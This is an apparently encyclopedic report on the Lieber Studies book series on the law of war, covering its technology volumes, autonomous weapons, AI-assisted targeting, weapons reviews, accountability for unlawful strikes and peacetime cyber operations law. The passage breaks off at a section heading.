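# The Lieber Studies book series on the law of war and emerging military technology

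## The series, its technology volumes and the law they interpret

The Lieber Studies is a series of scholarly books on the law of war, published since 2018 by Oxford University Press with the Lieber Institute for Law and Warfare, a research centre at the United States Military Academy at West Point. The academy's Department of Law founded the series. According to the institute's *Lieber Studies* page, it consists of monographs and edited volumes, which grow out of the institute's annual workshop. The series is named after Francis Lieber, the main drafter of the code of conduct that the Union Army issued in 1863, during the American Civil War. Thirteen volumes had appeared by the middle of 2026. Four of them (1, 2, 7 and 9) deal at length with military technology, including autonomous weapons, AI in targeting, cyber operations and data.

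### From workshop to book

*Legal Experts Share Insights at West Point to Elevate Military Law Dynamics* (Garcia, 2023), a report from a November 2023 workshop, shows how an edited volume is put together. The organisers chose the protection of civilians as the theme and looked for authors to write on questions with little existing scholarship. The authors sent draft chapters to Margaret Kotlik, an Army captain teaching at West Point, and Jelena Pejic, a former legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, then discussed them in panels at the academy. The book came out in spring 2025, edited by Pejic and Kotlik. Volume 7 took longer, from a workshop in 2019 to a book dated 2022, which is a long delay for a chapter on AI.

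In a monograph, one or two authors cover a single subject. Volume 3, for example, is a history of the doctrine lawyers used for almost two centuries to tell a civil war from a lesser rebellion.

Michael Schmitt, an American scholar who has led the drafting of several expert manuals on the law of war, has been general editor from the start. By volume 9 he shared the post with Sean Watts of West Point. Every volume's page carries a disclaimer that the books are not official publications of the academy, the Army or the Defense Department, that the views are the authors' own, and that the research uses public sources and contains no protected operational information. A chapter by a serving Army lawyer is therefore not a statement of American policy, and readers should not expect inside knowledge of classified systems.

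The volumes are:

1. Williams and Ford (2018), *Complex Battlespaces*
2. Alcala and Jensen (2019), *The Impact of Emerging Technologies on the Law of Armed Conflict*
3. McLaughlin (2020), *Recognition of Belligerency and the Law of Armed Conflict* (monograph)
4. Van Schaack (2020), *Imagining Justice for Syria* (monograph)
5. Kreß and Lawless (2020), *Necessity and Proportionality in International Peace and Security Law*
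6. Cohen and Zlotogorski (2021), *Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law* (monograph)
7. Waxman and Oakley (2022), *The Future Law of Armed Conflict*
8. Schmitt and Koschnitzky (2023), *Prisoners of War in Contemporary Conflict*
9. Dickinson and Berg (2024), *Big Data and Armed Conflict*
10. Sivakumaran and Burne (2024), *Making and Shaping the Law of Armed Conflict*
11. Pejic and Kotlik (2025), *Civilian Protection in Armed Conflict*
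12. Maddocks (2026), *Attribution of Non-State Actor Conduct During Armed Conflict* (monograph)
13. Guilfoyle and Maddocks (2026), *Armed Conflict and International Law in the Indo-Pacific Region*

The Lieber Institute's entries for volumes 7 and 8 repeat the page count, ISBN and date of volume 6. The details below for the four technology volumes therefore come mainly from library catalogues, which are more reliable.

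| Volume | Editors | Published | Pages | ISBN (hardback) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ford and Williams | December 2018 (copyright 2019) | 528 | 9780190915360 |
| 2 | Jensen and Alcala | September 2019 | 389 | 9780190915322 |
| 7 | Waxman and Oakley | 2022 | 306 | 9780197626054 |
| 9 | Dickinson and Berg | late 2023 online, 2024 in print | 365 | 9780197668610 |

### What the technology volumes cover

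Volume 1 came out of the October 2016 workshop that officially opened the institute. Its fourteen chapters fall into four parts, on complexity in legal regimes, governance, technology and cities, and only the technology part is relevant to this report. In it, Jack Beard applies the proportionality rule to drones, autonomous weapons, cyber capabilities and outer space, and Michael Meier discusses lethal autonomous weapons. Laurie Blank considers how much anyone needs to know about a weapon before using it, and Gary Corn writes about hostile cyber operations short of war.

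Volume 2 is entirely about technology. Its twelve chapters are grouped under compliance and accountability, precautions, and distinction. Their topics range from the case for regulating new weapons early to the use of AI to help people obey the law. One chapter, by Sephora Sultana and Hitoshi Nasu, is about soldiers made invisible by technology.

The institute worked with Columbia Law School on volume 7 and asked contributors to imagine the law in 2040. The fourteen chapters cover technology as well as neutrality, naval warfare, coalitions, private contractors and China. Ashley Deeks writes on software for targeting decisions, Paul Stephan on big data, Schmitt on cyber conflict and Rain Liivoja on soldiers enhanced by drugs or brain implants.

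Volume 9 is the most unified of the four. It opens with a fictional conflict that Mark Visger and the editors devised with the Army Cyber Institute. The twelve chapters that follow cover operations below the threshold of armed conflict, war itself, aid, atrocity investigations, and human rights.

The main cyber chapters are spread over these four volumes, and no volume deals only with cyber operations. The later volumes add a little, though volume 10 has no chapter on AI or cyber operations. In volume 11, Russell Buchan writes on the privacy of civilian data in war and Leah West on moving a country's data abroad. Volume 12 includes hackers among the non-state actors whose conduct a state may be responsible for. Volume 13 has chapters by Lauren Cherry on the cyber domain and Natalia Jevglevskaja on advanced technology that the United States, Britain and Australia share under their AUKUS partnership.

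### The law, with a depot and a bakery

Nearly every argument in these books depends on a few legal terms, which are easiest to explain with an old-fashioned case. Suppose one state's army invades another, and a few days later the defenders find the depot where the invaders keep their artillery shells. The depot is at the edge of a town, across the road from a bakery.

Jus ad bellum, the law on when a state may resort to force, determines whether the invaders had any right to cross the river. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence against an armed attack. International humanitarian law (IHL), which the books often call the law of armed conflict, governs how the two sides fight once the war has begun. According to the *Routledge Handbook of the Law of Armed Conflict*, IHL aims to spare people who take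 no direct part in the fighting and to limit violence to the amount needed to weaken the enemy's military potential. It binds both sides equally, so the defenders may not shell the bakery even though they are lawfully resisting an invasion.

Firing on the depot is an attack, meaning an act of violence against the adversary, but photographing it from a drone is not. Most targeting rules apply only to attacks. The depot is also a military objective because it contributes effectively to the invaders' military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. The bakery meets neither condition, so it remains a civilian object. Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, which here means the depot and the soldiers guarding it.

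Shells go astray, though, and the gunners know that people work across the road. Proportionality forbids the attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate. The test is what the commander expected beforehand. In the Lieber Institute's *Volume 2 Chapter Abstracts*, Blank says it is legally incorrect to judge proportionality from the damage that resulted, as journalists and campaigners often do. Precautions are feasible steps that make a bad outcome less likely, such as checking that the targeted shells are still there and firing when the bakery is shut. Article 57(1) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, contains a broader duty to take constant care to spare civilians in military operations generally.

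A weapons review should have come years earlier. *Emerging Technologies and LOAC Signaling* (Jensen, 2014) reproduces Article 36 of the same protocol, which requires states developing or buying a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but a Defense Department directive requires its weapons purchases to comply with the law of armed conflict.

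### Translating old rules

If the defenders instead leave the depot standing and delete the computer records the invaders could use to learn what is in it, is that an attack, and are the records an object at all? Laura Dickinson gives a harder case in her introduction to *Big Data and Armed Conflict* (2024), volume 9 of the Lieber Institute's series. In it, Ukrainian officers consider wiping a Russian company's server that feeds weapons systems and also holds civilian data. She calls many of the book's problems "translation questions" because the rules exist but must be applied to a setting their drafters did not know.

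Most authors in all four volumes take the treaty text and custom as given, look at what the technology does, and argue about which existing category fits. This method suits military lawyers, who have to advise commanders now and cannot wait for a treaty conference. Some contributors to the series question it. Dickinson suspects that some of the rules may be inadequate when private companies own so much of the data. Rebecca Crootof treats the need for new law as an open question, and opens volume 2 by weighing bans in advance, early regulation and a policy of wait and see. In the Lieber Institute's *Volume 1 Chapter Abstracts*, Blank worries that lawyers could change the law while thinking they are only applying it. The IHL test is whether a commander acted reasonably in the circumstances, but people faced with an unfamiliar machine want certainty about how it will behave, and lawyers might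 let that demand into the test.

Marko Milanovic, also in volume 1, argues that in most of today's wars the law is clear enough and the parties break it. In his view, those fighting in Syria and Yemen would have prevented much suffering by following just the basic rules of distinction. Hard questions of interpretation arise mostly in a smaller group of conflicts, especially those where Western powers intervene. His point is relevant to the technology volumes, which are mostly addressed to armed forces that consult their lawyers before acting.

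### Why the authors expect no new treaties

Sir Adam Roberts makes the historical case for working with old law in the first chapter of volume 7. *Guest Post*, David Graham's review on Duke University's Lawfire blog, summarizes his argument that states have often hurried to conclude agreements on advancing technologies that too few governments then ratified or that did little in practice. Roberts counts three of his six examples as failures: the Hague declarations of 1899 and 1907 on balloons, the 1923 Hague Rules of Air Warfare, and the 1936 London agreement on submarine warfare. He sees some present success in the 1907 Hague convention on contact mines at sea, the landmine rules of 1980 and 1997, and the 1925 Geneva Protocol on gas and bacteriological weapons, but hesitates to say it will last.

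The three failures and three partial successes are a reason to avoid rushing into new treaties, but they don't show that treaties on weapons are futile. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which is not among the six, came before such weapons had spread to the battlefield. Roberts names AI weapons, cyberspace, weapons in space and the wartime environment as possible subjects for agreement. He is cautious partly because a new treaty can complicate operations by coalitions whose members have signed different treaties, and because negotiators who reopen an old text may lose protections it already contains. He sees real value in the growing practice of writing expert manuals instead.

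Graham finds the other contributors "almost unanimous" in believing that newly negotiated agreements will not regulate the changes they describe. They expect existing law to be adapted and custom to develop slowly through state practice. Recent diplomacy partly fits this prediction, in that one Global Initiative seeks political commitment to IHL rather than new rules. More than 100 states had joined it by May 2026, according to the Lieber Institute's *LOAC and Information Warfare in the Indo-Pacific* (2026), and its closing conference is due to meet in Jordan on 7 December 2026.

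Still, the forecasts in volume 7 deserve some caution because, as Roberts warns, people who predict future war focus on technology and neglect politics. In the next chapter, Terry Gill predicted that AI would have little effect on jus ad bellum but that hypersonic missiles would have a large one, because they may leave no time to judge whether an attack is imminent. Gill also wrote that no major power had openly repudiated the Charter system. Russia later launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Graham concludes that several of Gill's critical assumptions no longer hold.

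### Who writes the books

The authors are mainly law professors and serving or former military lawyers, most of them American. A colonel, a lieutenant colonel and a Navy commander wrote or co-wrote chapters of volume 2, and a brigadier general wrote its foreword. Volume 7 is more international, with contributors from Britain, the Netherlands, Australia and Canada. The pool of contributors is fairly small. Gary Corn contributed to volumes 1, 2 and 9, and Dickinson contributed to volumes 2 and 7 and co-edited volume 9. Schmitt, besides editing the series, wrote the chapter on cyber conflict in volume 7 and two chapters in volume 9. Jennifer Maddocks, who wrote volume 12 and co-edited volume 13, was a British Army lawyer for more than thirteen years and began her doctorate under Schmitt, according to Just Security's profile *Jenny Maddocks*.

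Such authors know how a strike gets approved. They may also be quicker to see how a new restriction would hamper an army than how civilians suffer without it. Geoffrey Corn argues in volume 1 that limits on heavy weapons in cities could raise the danger to civilians. In the same book Thomas Ayres and Jeffrey Thurnher complain of outsiders trying to tilt the law towards humanitarian concerns, and in volume 2 Watts advises states to re-examine precautions and lower public expectations of them. But the contributors do not all agree. Eric Talbot Jensen and Alan Hickey argue in volume 2, contrary to the general direction of Watts's chapter, that better technology should raise the standard of what counts as a feasible precaution.

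Reviews are of limited help here because Graham, a retired colonel who chaired the international law department at the Army's legal school, comes from the same profession. His review is admiring, though he disagrees on some details. Deeks thinks the military may be reluctant to share with other agencies the power to interpret international humanitarian law for its algorithms, and Graham comments that it *will* be.

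The larger omission is the practice of non-Western states. The editors of volume 10 admit, in the Lieber Institute's *Making and Shaping the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), that lawyers who cite "State practice" tend to mean the practice of Western states. This is a serious gap in a method that relies on practice to settle what old rules mean. Some of what it misses came up at a workshop in Singapore in April 2026, where Colonel Bagus Jatmiko pointed out that many Southeast Asian states buy military AI they cannot fully audit, and that systems trained on foreign data may misidentify the region's ships and people, according to NUS CIL's *AI Manual Workshop* (2026).

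### The manual on AI in warfare

That workshop, at the National University of Singapore's Centre for International Law (NUS CIL), was one of many contributing to the Lieber Institute's next large project, the *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*. Until recently it was called the West Point Manual. Schmitt and Watts direct the project, and Klaudia Klonowska is its managing director. They intend the manual as a practitioners' guide for commanders and legal advisers, covering the development, fielding and use of AI.

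The drafters aim to clarify existing law without creating new law. Watts told the Singapore meeting that the project is modeled on the Tallinn Manuals, in which groups of experts set out how international law applies to cyber operations. The drafters want to record the range of reasonable legal views rather than promote one. Subject experts contribute, editors review, a "red team" challenges the draft, and consultations with outside experts and governments follow. The project began with lethal autonomous weapons and has since widened to other military AI, including decision-support software, which informs human targeting decisions without making them. Watts listed four problems under study: how people and machines work together, how to classify data, how to deal with systems that nobody can fully explain, and how such systems can fail or come under attack.

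Some of the invited speakers doubted that clarification would be enough. Zhixiong Huang argued in Singapore for a binding treaty on military AI because existing law leaves gaps in accountability and moral responsibility. Huang conceded that divisions among the major military powers make such a treaty hard to reach.

Drafting began on 15 January 2025. Partner institutions have since held workshops on subjects including naval warfare, cyber operations, state responsibility, and chemical, biological and nuclear materials. The institute expects the work to run into 2027, and NUS CIL's *AI Law and Governance* page lists 2028 as the expected publication year.

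## Autonomous weapons and AI-assisted targeting

The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dickinson 2018), a chapter in volume 2, compares this with other definitions. The department calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that a human operator has selected. The International Committee of the Red Cross does not make this distinction in the 2011 report Dickinson cites. Its definition covers a weapon that can detect a type of target on its own and then fire, even if a person first deployed it. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, classifies weapons by the operator's role. A person "in the loop" must order each use of force, a person "on the loop" can override the machine, and a weapon with the human "out of the loop"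 needs no human input.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on the definition. Israel's Harpy, which searches for enemy radars and dives onto them, appears autonomous under the Defense Department's definition. Dickinson uses the Harpy as an example but also writes that no fully autonomous weapons are in operation. She draws on Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who reserve the term for machines that choose among targets by some kind of computation. They exclude landmines, which nobody can aim.

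Anderson and Waxman also point out that autonomy is a matter of degree. One system alerts an operator to a threat and waits for an order, while another fires unless the operator vetoes the shot. A more advanced one might estimate the civilian harm and hold its fire if the estimate exceeds a set level. The degree of autonomy also depends on how much time the operator has to intervene. More than 30 countries already had systems that defend bases and vehicles against incoming rockets and shells, and these often give the operator only a moment to object.

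Defense Department Directive 3000.09 does not ban lethal autonomous weapons, although Dickinson describes American policy as a "temporary ban" on fully autonomous ones. The 2012 version required senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, with exemptions for some categories, such as supervised systems defending ships and bases. The department kept this review when it reissued the directive in January 2023. Both versions require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither specifies what level is appropriate, so department officials decide whether a weapon meets the requirement.

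### Whether such weapons can be lawful

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), a chapter of volume 1, Michael Meier contrasts the campaign for a treaty ban with the view that autonomy is a natural step towards more discriminating weapons. He addresses the dispute by examining what autonomy means, the Defense Department's plans, existing legal principles and the weapons review.

In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) had already responded to the call for a ban on legal grounds. They concluded that the law might prohibit some conceivable systems outright, but that others would be unlawful only if used in a way that broke the rules. On this approach, an anti-submarine weapon in empty ocean must be assessed separately from a robot with a rifle in a market.

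Peter Margulies argues in volume 2 that AI can improve compliance with the law of war, because many bad strikes begin with bad information. Software could warn planners that they lack a relevant fact, call off an attack when civilians come into view, or detect that a team has become too attached to its first theory about a target. The American strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 supports his case, because a fairly simple program could have caught a mistake that officers missed. According to Dickinson's account, officers who had the hospital on a no-strike list received the target's coordinates and didn't notice that the two matched.

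Critics reply that distinction and proportionality need human judgement. Markus Wagner, whom Dickinson cites, doubts that even a sophisticated weapon could tell an armed terrorist from a child with a toy gun. The objection about distinction is the weaker one, since recognition improves with better sensors and models. Proportionality is harder, because no amount of data can determine how many civilian deaths would be excessive in an attack on an ammunition depot. A commander can make that judgement before launch, but it may no longer hold if the weapon circles over a town for hours and circumstances change before it strikes.

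In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) challenges the assumption that humans set a high standard, since soldiers get angry, trust their first impressions and make mistakes under pressure. In *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) replies that there is no benchmark for comparing humans with autonomous weapons, because good statistics on human targeting errors are missing. States also haven't agreed on what error rate would make a weapon indiscriminate. Bo adds that many states admit it is difficult to train a system to recognise people who are wounded, surrendering or no longer fighting.

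Shany's *Programmed to Obey* (2025) argues that even strictly lawful use of autonomous weapons could conflict with the humanitarian ethos behind IHL. Whether such a conflict makes the weapons illegal depends partly on the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that protects people under "the principles of humanity" where no specific rule covers them. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), thinks the clause could make weapons without meaningful human control unlawful. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, finds that state practice supports a narrower reading, in which the clause helps lawyers interpret other rules but prohibits nothing by itself.

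### Deeks's law-algorithm-law process

Ashley Deeks thinks software that advises people will reach the battlefield sooner than autonomous weapons, and her chapter in volume 7, *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict* (Deeks, 2020), is about how to build it. Programmers have managed to encode some law, such as the tax rules in TurboTax, but the main principles of international humanitarian law are abstract and depend heavily on context. Deeks therefore proposes that militaries build software that predicts legally relevant facts and leaves the legal conclusion to people, instead of trying to code the law itself.

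The process has three phases. In the first, lawyers and programmers identify the rules that govern the operation and the facts most relevant to them. *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict* (Lieber Institute, 2022), Deeks's own summary of the chapter, uses the example of predicting whether a person poses an imperative threat to security. Relevant features might include hostile acts, age, past detentions, links to armed groups, employment, tribal relationships and communications.

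In the second, technical phase, programmers work with lawyers and military operators to build those features into the algorithm and train it on past cases. Deeks suggests making the tool narrow and having it show only high-confidence predictions. In the third phase, the tool gives a prediction with a confidence level, and a military lawyer decides whether the person or object meets the legal test and advises the commander. The name "law-algorithm-law" reflects the use of law both before and after the algorithm.

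This is more realistic than trying to write proportionality into code, but much depends on the first two phases. If officers wrongly detained people in the past, a model trained on their decisions will learn the mistakes. The list of features also suits detention better than killing. A tribal relationship may help an analyst decide whom to investigate, but it doesn't make anyone a lawful target, so a military should not use a tool built for detention to decide whom to kill.

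Deeks thinks putting numbers on the factors would have another benefit, because it would press commanders to give reasons for their decisions. In Graham's account of her argument, every commander has a "personal algorithm", which is why one officer approves a strike that another refuses. Militaries may, however, prefer to keep their reasoning opaque. Deeks also expects fewer opportunities to keep lawyers in the process over the coming decades, as war speeds up into what she calls "hyperwar".

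### An illustration: 84 flagged people

The last phase can't be a formality. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people live in a district and 40 of them are fighters. A classifier flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of the civilians.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Civilians | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 84 | 916 | 1,000 |

Only 36 of the 84 flagged people (43%) are fighters. The error rate for civilians is low, but civilians are so numerous that the false flags outnumber the true ones. The manufacturer could still truthfully advertise that the tool classifies 94.8% of people correctly, although a tool that flagged nobody would classify 96% correctly.

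IHL requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. A flag from this classifier is therefore a reason to look more closely, and an attack based on the flag alone would be unlawful. If analysts then applied a second test with the same error rates, and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, about 32 fighters and two civilians would remain, so roughly 93% of those left would be fighters. But if the second test relies on the same phone records, it may repeat the same mistakes and remove hardly anyone. A quick check that the target is male, as some reports from Gaza describe, would clear the women but leave every wrongly flagged man on the list.

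Even for the confirmed fighters, the commander must consider who else is nearby, whether attacking at another time or with a smaller weapon would spare those people, and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive.

The share of correct flags also depends on how many of the people present are fighters. In a camp where 400 of 1,000 people are fighters, the same classifier would flag 360 fighters and 30 civilians, so 92% of its flags would be right. Bo points out more generally that an accuracy rate comes from a sample and may not hold in new circumstances. Raising the confidence threshold, as Deeks suggests, would normally reduce false flags but cause the classifier to miss more fighters.

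### What a weapons review can add

The person reading the screen may not know any of these figures, and a weapons review is one way to pass them on. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I covers both weapons and "means" of warfare. Buchan argues that decision-support systems count as means if they inform targeting, as Israel's systems in Gaza do, but that navigation software does not count. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so a separate classifier could go unreviewed there even though it affects every strike. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons.

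States that do hold weapons reviews face technical problems. Developers can't always explain why a neural network behaves as it does, so good test results may be partly luck. An enemy might also alter a school bus so that the system classifies it as a military transport.

Buchan's remedy is for reviewers to set conditions on a weapon's use and make sure they reach the commander. He imagines an armed autonomous vehicle that distinguishes civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well otherwise. Reviewers should give commanders a checklist that limits the vehicle to situations where it performs well. For the classifier above, a useful condition would state what share of flags is likely to be wrong in a mostly civilian district.

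Views also differ on when a weapon needs another legal review. Buchan would require one when the weapon changes materially or the state's legal obligations change, while Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. Australia's approach seems better for systems that keep learning, since their behaviour can change without anyone deciding to modify them. The book described in ESIL's *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* also proposes widening the review to cover the targeting rules that apply to the weapon's autonomous functions.

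### Who answers for an unlawful strike

Dickinson starts with six questions about accountability from Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law: who is accountable, to whom, for what, through which process, by what standard and with what consequences. An autonomous weapon makes the first question hard to answer, because the weapon can kill someone but cannot be held to account, and the people around it may not have made the decision that led to the death.

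Criminal law usually requires that someone acted wilfully, which includes recklessness. A programmer who designs a weapon to kill civilians meets that standard. Dickinson takes a harder case from Rebecca Crootof, in which a weapon causes what would be a serious violation, but nobody intended it or acted recklessly. Something similar happened in Iraq in 2003, when an American Patriot battery misidentified a British aircraft as a missile. The system for identifying friendly aircraft also failed, the operator accepted the misidentification, and the aircraft's crew died. This was friendly fire, not a war crime, but the same errors could kill civilians.

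Command responsibility holds superiors liable for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about. It may not apply to autonomous weapons, because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and a machine has no criminal intent. Jens Ohlin suggests treating the weapon like a bureaucracy, whose head can be guilty because they control it. Dickinson answers that people may not have effective control of a complex weapon, and that the law on recklessness is unclear.

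Tort law covers careless as well as deliberate harm, so it fits accidents better than criminal law does. Crootof proposes "war torts" for which states would be responsible, since states can compensate victims and correct the weapons. Dickinson isn't sure what this adds, because states are already responsible for violations of IHL by their forces. Finding a court is also difficult. The International Court of Justice has limited jurisdiction and hears cases only between states, while domestic courts may grant governments and contractors immunity.

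### Inquiries and discipline

She proposes taking administrative accountability more seriously, meaning non-criminal inquiries, discipline and institutional reform. Her main example is the Kunduz strike, which killed 42 people. The Army's investigators found that the aircraft had left before receiving the no-strike list, that its video link had failed and that troops who couldn't see the target had confirmed it. They concluded that personnel had violated the law of war but had committed no war crimes. Sixteen service members, including a general, received discipline ranging from retraining to removal from command. The defence secretary also ordered reviews of training, command systems and the rules for using force.

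The four countries that Dickinson examines have similar tools:

- **Canada:** Commanders can order a summary investigation. For serious matters, they or the defence minister can convene a board of at least two officers.
- **Australia:** An incident usually leads first to a quick assessment. More serious cases can go to a board or commission that can compel civilian witnesses and generally sits in public.
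- **United Kingdom:** The armed forces hold service inquiries, and ministers can set up commissions outside the military.
- **United States:** Options run from a commander's informal inquiry to an Army investigation, an inspector general or an outside advisory committee. Penalties include reprimands, loss of pay and reduction in rank.

These inquiries mainly establish facts, and they can examine an organisation as well as a person. After the Patriot shootdowns, a mostly civilian task force studied the system and recommended ways to reduce the risk. Dickinson also cites a military inquiry that blamed a pilot for rushing a decision to bomb but recommended no disciplinary action. She presents it as part of the Patriot case, although a pilot's decision to bomb doesn't match either shootdown she describes.

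She finds some legal basis for such measures in the Geneva Conventions, which require states to suppress all breaches, not just war crimes. But the Conventions leave the form of these measures open. Officials choose whether to investigate, how severely to punish and how much to publish, and the investigators may not be independent. Eugene Fidell, a military justice expert, argued that a partly open court of inquiry would have earned more trust after Kunduz.

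Dickinson acknowledges these limits, but her choice of countries makes the method look stronger than it may be elsewhere, because all four have well-developed systems of military law. The Kunduz inquiry also followed wide public criticism of the strike on a hospital run by a well-known international organisation. A family in a remote village would have much less influence. Inquiries have the great advantage of not requiring proof of criminal intent, but they still need a government willing to hold them.

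### The accountability debate in 2025 and 2026

Kevin Jon Heller argues that this gap matters only if it is larger than the one that already exists when human soldiers make honest mistakes. Bo objects that the existing gap isn't inevitable either, and that separating human from machine error makes little sense when programmers, data labellers, analysts and software all contribute to a strike. She warns against blaming whoever is closest to the strike. In some aviation accidents, pilots were still blamed even though automated systems had taken over more and more of the flying.

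Bo expects courts to pay less attention to direct intent and more to known risks and failures of supervision. For example, a commander who knows that most people the classifier flags are civilians, and strikes them anyway, could hardly call the deaths an accident. An officer who was not told about the error rate might have a defence, and attention would then shift to those who approved and supplied the tool. When Bo wrote, there had been no prosecutions for war crimes involving AI-enabled targeting, so no court had tested the idea.

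Mako is less consistent on command responsibility. He says the doctrine fails for autonomous weapons because it was designed for human hierarchies, but then recommends it as a key mechanism against commanders who deploy weapons with serious, foreseeable defects. Dickinson's point that there is no guilty subordinate applies to these commanders too, so courts would have to extend the doctrine or charge the commander directly for taking the risk.

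Speakers at the April 2026 workshop in Singapore divided along similar lines, according to NUS CIL. Mun-eon Park thought conditional intent might cover people who foresee unlawful harm and go ahead anyway, and he suggested insurance and compensation for cases where prosecution fails. Fan Yang proposed assessing humans and machines together as a "hybrid" agent. Drexx Laggui described a fictional weapon that kills civilians within milliseconds, too fast for an operator to intervene. He argued that investigators could still trace responsibility through purchasing, testing, deployment and command decisions if they had the training data, logs and override records. The panel left the disagreement to the drafters of the AI manual.

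Laggui's proposal fits well with Dickinson's, since investigators could use such records in an administrative inquiry. Dickinson's chapter, however, includes no requirement that the weapon keep them.

### What has overtaken the chapters

Dickinson wrote in 2018 that full autonomy might be decades away, but that forecast depended on a strict definition and is now a poor guide to current weapons. Mako describes the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2, which wait over an area and use AI to detect and engage targets that meet preset conditions. Most of the technologies he surveys have already been used in conflicts. The legal analysis in these chapters has held up better than the forecasts. In *Emerging Technologies and Targeting During Armed Conflict*, co-written by an editor of volume 2, Hofstetter and Jensen (2026) still consider the core principles robust, though militaries will have to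 adapt how they apply them.

Dickinson described the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons as partly deadlocked. According to Mako, over 120 countries had endorsed a new treaty by March 2026, but he thought the talks were highly unlikely to produce a binding protocol by that year's deadline. The United States, China and Russia were resisting binding restrictions that might take away their technological edge. Mako's forecast matches the expectation in volume 7 that states will adapt existing law instead of negotiating new treaties.

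## Cyber operations outside armed conflict

Most hostile cyber operations take place between states that are not at war with each other, so IHL does not apply to them. Jus ad bellum still applies, as do the general rules on how states must treat each other in peacetime. In volume 7, Schmitt's (2022) chapter *The law of cyber conflict* covers five topics in this law: sovereignty, intervention, due diligence, use of force and responses.

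Suppose one state's intelligence service breaks into the computers that run a foreign port. Nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged, but the cranes stand idle for three days and ships queue outside the harbour.

### Why states keep the law vague

Schmitt doesn't expect a treaty to settle such cases. In the Lieber Institute's *The Law of Cyber Conflict*, his summary of the chapter, he explains that many governments first want to agree on what existing law means for cyberspace. Australia warned at the UN that a treaty would take years and end at the lowest common denominator. Schmitt wrote in 2022 that a cybercrime treaty proposed by Russia was "dead in the water", but the UN General Assembly adopted a cybercrime convention in December 2024. That convention is about catching criminals and does not settle what one state may do to another's networks.

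Schmitt thinks new customary law is just as unlikely. Custom forms when states behave consistently and believe the law requires it. But states conduct most cyber operations in secret, and secret operations don't contribute to custom. He also knew of no state that had claimed a new customary rule for cyberspace. The remaining option is to interpret existing rules, but governments have been cautious about that too, because any interpretation that restrains a rival also restrains them.

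A government that believes law deters its adversaries will want clear rules with low thresholds, which also make it easier to justify a response. A government that expects its adversaries to ignore the law may prefer vague rules, which let it decide case by case what to call an operation and how to answer it, but also give its adversaries the same freedom.

Vague rules can also lead to escalation. If the port's government thinks the intrusion was unlawful, it may respond with measures that the law permits only against a wrongdoer. An intruder that thinks it acted lawfully will then see that response as the first offence and retaliate. Schmitt favours clarity, though he warns against setting rules in too much detail while the technology is hard to predict.

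### Sovereignty and the British dissent

According to the Tallinn Manual 2.0, which Schmitt directed, a state can violate another's sovereignty without sending anyone across the border. A remote operation can do so by infringing the other state's territorial inviolability through its effects there, or by disrupting an inherently governmental function, such as running an election. Stopping the cranes would have a fair chance of counting as a violation.

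Schmitt (2020) recounts that Britain's attorney general denied that international law contains a rule of sovereignty for cyber operations, while accepting the ban on intervention and the right of self-defence. On this view, an operation that stops the cranes at a port is lawful unless it amounts to intervention or a use of force. This gives British agencies more room to work inside foreign networks, but Britain can't complain of a breach of sovereignty if a foreign service does this to a British port.

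France takes nearly the opposite position, holding that cyber operations that cause effects on French territory violate its sovereignty. By 2022, even Britain's closest intelligence partners had not adopted the British view. Canada accepted the sovereignty rule, and the United States, Australia and New Zealand had not taken a firm position. Graham reads Schmitt's chapter as suggesting that the United States has kept open the option of joining the majority. The African Union's 2024 common position is stricter than the Tallinn Manual because it treats a state's unauthorised access to systems in another state's territory as unlawful even if it causes no harm.

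### Intervention and due diligence

A cyber operation is a prohibited intervention if it is coercive and concerns a matter that international law leaves to the target state, such as its economic system or foreign policy. If the intruders stopped the cranes to make the port's government drop its trade sanctions, the operation would meet both conditions. If they only wanted to find out whether they could stop the cranes, coercion would be hard to show.

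States broadly accept the rule but disagree about what counts as coercion. Graham notes that some of the debate has been about interpreting the rule to avoid the British position on sovereignty. An unclear definition of coercion suits a government that wants to condemn foreign meddling as coercion but describe its own as influence.

Due diligence covers operations that a state did not carry out. If hackers use servers in its territory to violate another state's rights, with serious adverse consequences, the state must act to stop them. Schmitt sees more governments accepting this duty as binding law, partly because they have realised how limited it is. It requires only feasible measures and does not require a state to prevent operations before they happen. Governments that leave the duty uncertain avoid having to explain why they let a known group keep operating.

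### When a cyber operation is a use of force

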